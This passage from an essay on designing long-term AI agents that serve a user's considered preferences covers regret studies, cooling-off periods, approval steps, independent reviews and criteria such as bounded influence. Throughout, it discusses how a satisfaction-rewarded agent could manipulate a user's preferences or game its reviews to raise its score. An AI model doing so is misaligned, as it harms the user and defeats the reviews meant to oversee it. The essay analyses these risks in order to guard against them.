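| Rating once they knew what they had bought (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly differed, so a company relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. This is some of the best evidence for any of these safeguards.

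Liang and colleagues' work mostly concerns mistaken beliefs, though. Whether a television has the required resolution is a matter of fact, and participants learned the answer within minutes. Their mathematical model also gives each user one fixed set of preferences. A year after moving, the woman can say whether she uses the study in her new house, which would show if the agent had oversold it. But by then she has also adapted to the house, and the agent has had a year to change what she wants. If the agent is rewarded only according to her later verdict, it has the same incentive to change her preferences as an agent scored by her final preferences.

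People's judgments in hindsight also vary a lot. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) found that stable differences between people accounted for only about 20% of the variation in how much they regretted their social media sessions. The other 80% was between sessions by the same person, and some of it must reflect actual differences in how bad the sessions were. An agent should therefore ask about particular decisions, and ask more than once about important ones, rather than judge how regretful its user is in general.

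### Waiting, approving and committing

A cooling-off period separates passing wishes from lasting ones by giving the passing ones time to fade. In the earlier example, the woman's enthusiasm after a weekend in a friend's garden halved every month, so an eighth of it is left after three months, whereas a lasting interest would not have weakened. If her interest is real, she loses three months of gardening, and a good house may sell while she waits. The delay also does little good if the agent keeps showing her greenhouses during it, because that could keep a passing enthusiasm alive.

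Small reversible steps limit the damage from a wrong guess, provided the user knows which steps the agent is taking. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, describes "delegation regret", which the students felt even when the agent had made no mistake. They expected to approve the final step separately, even when they had explicitly requested the action. The regret was strongest in a task involving email. Several students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their files without telling them. An agent could draft and compare freely, then stop before it sends, signs or pays. But if it stops twenty times a day, the user will probably start approving things without reading them.

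Some instructions need protection from the user's own later requests. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice asks her assistant to forget her ban on unhealthy food. The assistant could require her to confirm the request on a set date a month later before agreeing.

Suppose she tries to cancel the instruction once a month, feels tempted on one day in ten, and confirms only if she is tempted on the set date. Each attempt then has a 10% chance of succeeding, so she has a 72% chance of cancelling within a year. Requiring two confirmations a month apart cuts this to about 11%. If she has really changed her mind, she has to wait two months. That seems acceptable for a diet, but she would need a faster way to cancel an instruction that is making her ill.

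### Who measures satisfaction

The agent shouldn't run the reviews that determine its score. Kanwal and Tran separate an AI's actions from what they call the interaction structure, which is how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. In their model, designers and institutions control that structure. In the woman's case, a separate organization could choose the dates and wording of her reviews and keep her answers from the agent until she agrees to share them.

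Separation prevents the agent from choosing a convenient Monday, but not from talking to her on the other 364 days. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will hold back sufficiently capable agents, and this agent can reach the person who gives the answers without breaking any encryption. Separation can also fail if the company keeps whichever version of the agent gets the best reviews, because the reviews then become a reward.

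### Which changes are acceptable?

All these mechanisms need some standard for how much a person may change, and in what way. Kanwal and Tran's Constructive Alignment has five criteria, which limit what a system may do while it tries to improve someone's life:

| Criterion | What it requires | How an agent's developers could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little lasting conflict between her immediate wants and deeper commitments | Ask what she feels like doing and what she would be glad to have done, then compare |
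| Reflective endorsement | Looking back, she doesn't wish for another course that was readily available | Ask her, but only afterwards |
| Bounded influence | Limits on how far her preferences move from a baseline | Estimate the average effect across many users |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind her preferences don't grow | Compare her beliefs with the facts |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain her wishes, the more the system keeps her options open | Count which decisions she could still reverse |

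Epistemic integrity is the easiest to measure. Kanwal and Tran suggest the Brier score for forecasts, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the builders have a 70% chance of finishing by April, but the agent has led the woman to think it is 20%. Her score on forecasts like this would average 0.46, compared with 0.21 if she believed the true figure, and the gap would become obvious over a few dozen of them.

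A similar test could catch an agent that shows her only houses that are genuine but small and damp. An interviewer could ask her what share of homes in her price range have a garden and check her answer against the market.

The other criteria are harder to use. An agent could improve inner coherence by wearing down her commitments until nothing conflicts with her immediate wants. Bounded influence has two limits:

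d(θ with the agent, θ under the baseline) ≤ δ at every step

sum of these distances over all steps ≤ B

Here θ stands for the preferences she would be expected to have, and d measures how far apart two sets of preferences are. In the formula, δ limits distance, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. An agent could shift her preferences by the full δ in an afternoon. A speed limit would have to compare the distance at each step with the distance at the step before.

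The criteria are a useful list of things to check, but a developer couldn't build an agent from them yet. They leave the limits and the baseline for others to choose, and they include no formula for empowerment. Doing nothing is sometimes the wrong baseline, for example when someone is addicted and would stay addicted if left alone.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to judge AI systems by the standards of their roles. They still accept learning a reward function for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other on one scale. But a general assistant would aim at the ideal of a good assistant instead of the user's preferences.

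Norms help with the manipulation problem. If a norm forbids an assistant from misleading its user about the builders, the assistant can't satisfy it by making her easier to please. Norms can also protect people whom a single user's preferences leave out, such as this user's mother, who sold her own flat to move in.

But norms like "be a good assistant" are too general to settle most of an agent's choices, such as whether to look for a garden or a shorter commute. Any sensible version will require the agent to respect the user's considered wishes, and the agent still has to decide which wishes those are. Norms can also drift. Once most households have an agent, people will get their idea of a good assistant largely from the agents they use, and the companies that sell them will have influenced the standard their agents have to meet. Role-based norms therefore work better as limits on how an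 agent pursues someone's preferences than as a substitute for those preferences.

### Rules for the ten-year agent

A combination of these safeguards could divide the woman's affairs as follows:

| Rule | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Update daily | Tastes in food and films, how she likes messages worded, prices, travel times |
| Update only after reflection | Where she lives, who lives with her, large debts, long-term aims and the reasons for them, standing commitments |
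| Never optimize | Her satisfaction score, her expectations, her attachment to the agent, her approval at the next review |

The daily updates need few safeguards because mistakes do little harm and the user will notice them. For decisions that need reflection, the agent waits three months and arranges a trial when possible. An outside interviewer also asks her about these decisions on a date set in advance. She can name emergencies that shorten the wait. Between reviews, the agent plans according to her current aims and gets her approval before making any commitment that would last beyond the next review.

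The agent still needs a reward. Its developers could base the reward on whether each completed task did what she asked for, judged after the consequences are known, and deduct points when her forecasts get worse. The agent can still use her satisfaction score as a cue to ask whether she wants to change anything, and it loses no reward if she says no.

When she says in year four that she wants to live near her sister, the agent records the wish and her reason without arguing. If she says the same at the review, it rents her a flat there for six months before anyone sells the house.

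These rules would still fail some people. Suppose that in year seven Martin and Owen each ask their agent to sell their home in town and buy a remote cottage. Both wait three months, give the interviewer the same answers, hold accurate beliefs about rural life and enjoy a trial winter. Neither agent gained anything from the change.

Owen has slowly come to like solitude, and would have even without an agent. Martin used to ring his neighbour when a pipe leaked and spend an hour on the phone with friends to arrange a dinner. His agent took over those jobs at his request, and he gradually lost touch with people and then stopped wanting to see them. In his first month with the agent, he had listed his friends among the things he cared about most.

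An inaction baseline would distinguish the two men's cases, but after seven years nobody can estimate one. The agents buy both cottages, which is right for Owen but helps Martin settle into an isolation that his agent caused and he never chose. A stricter rule that refused both purchases would protect Martin, but it would also overrule Owen.
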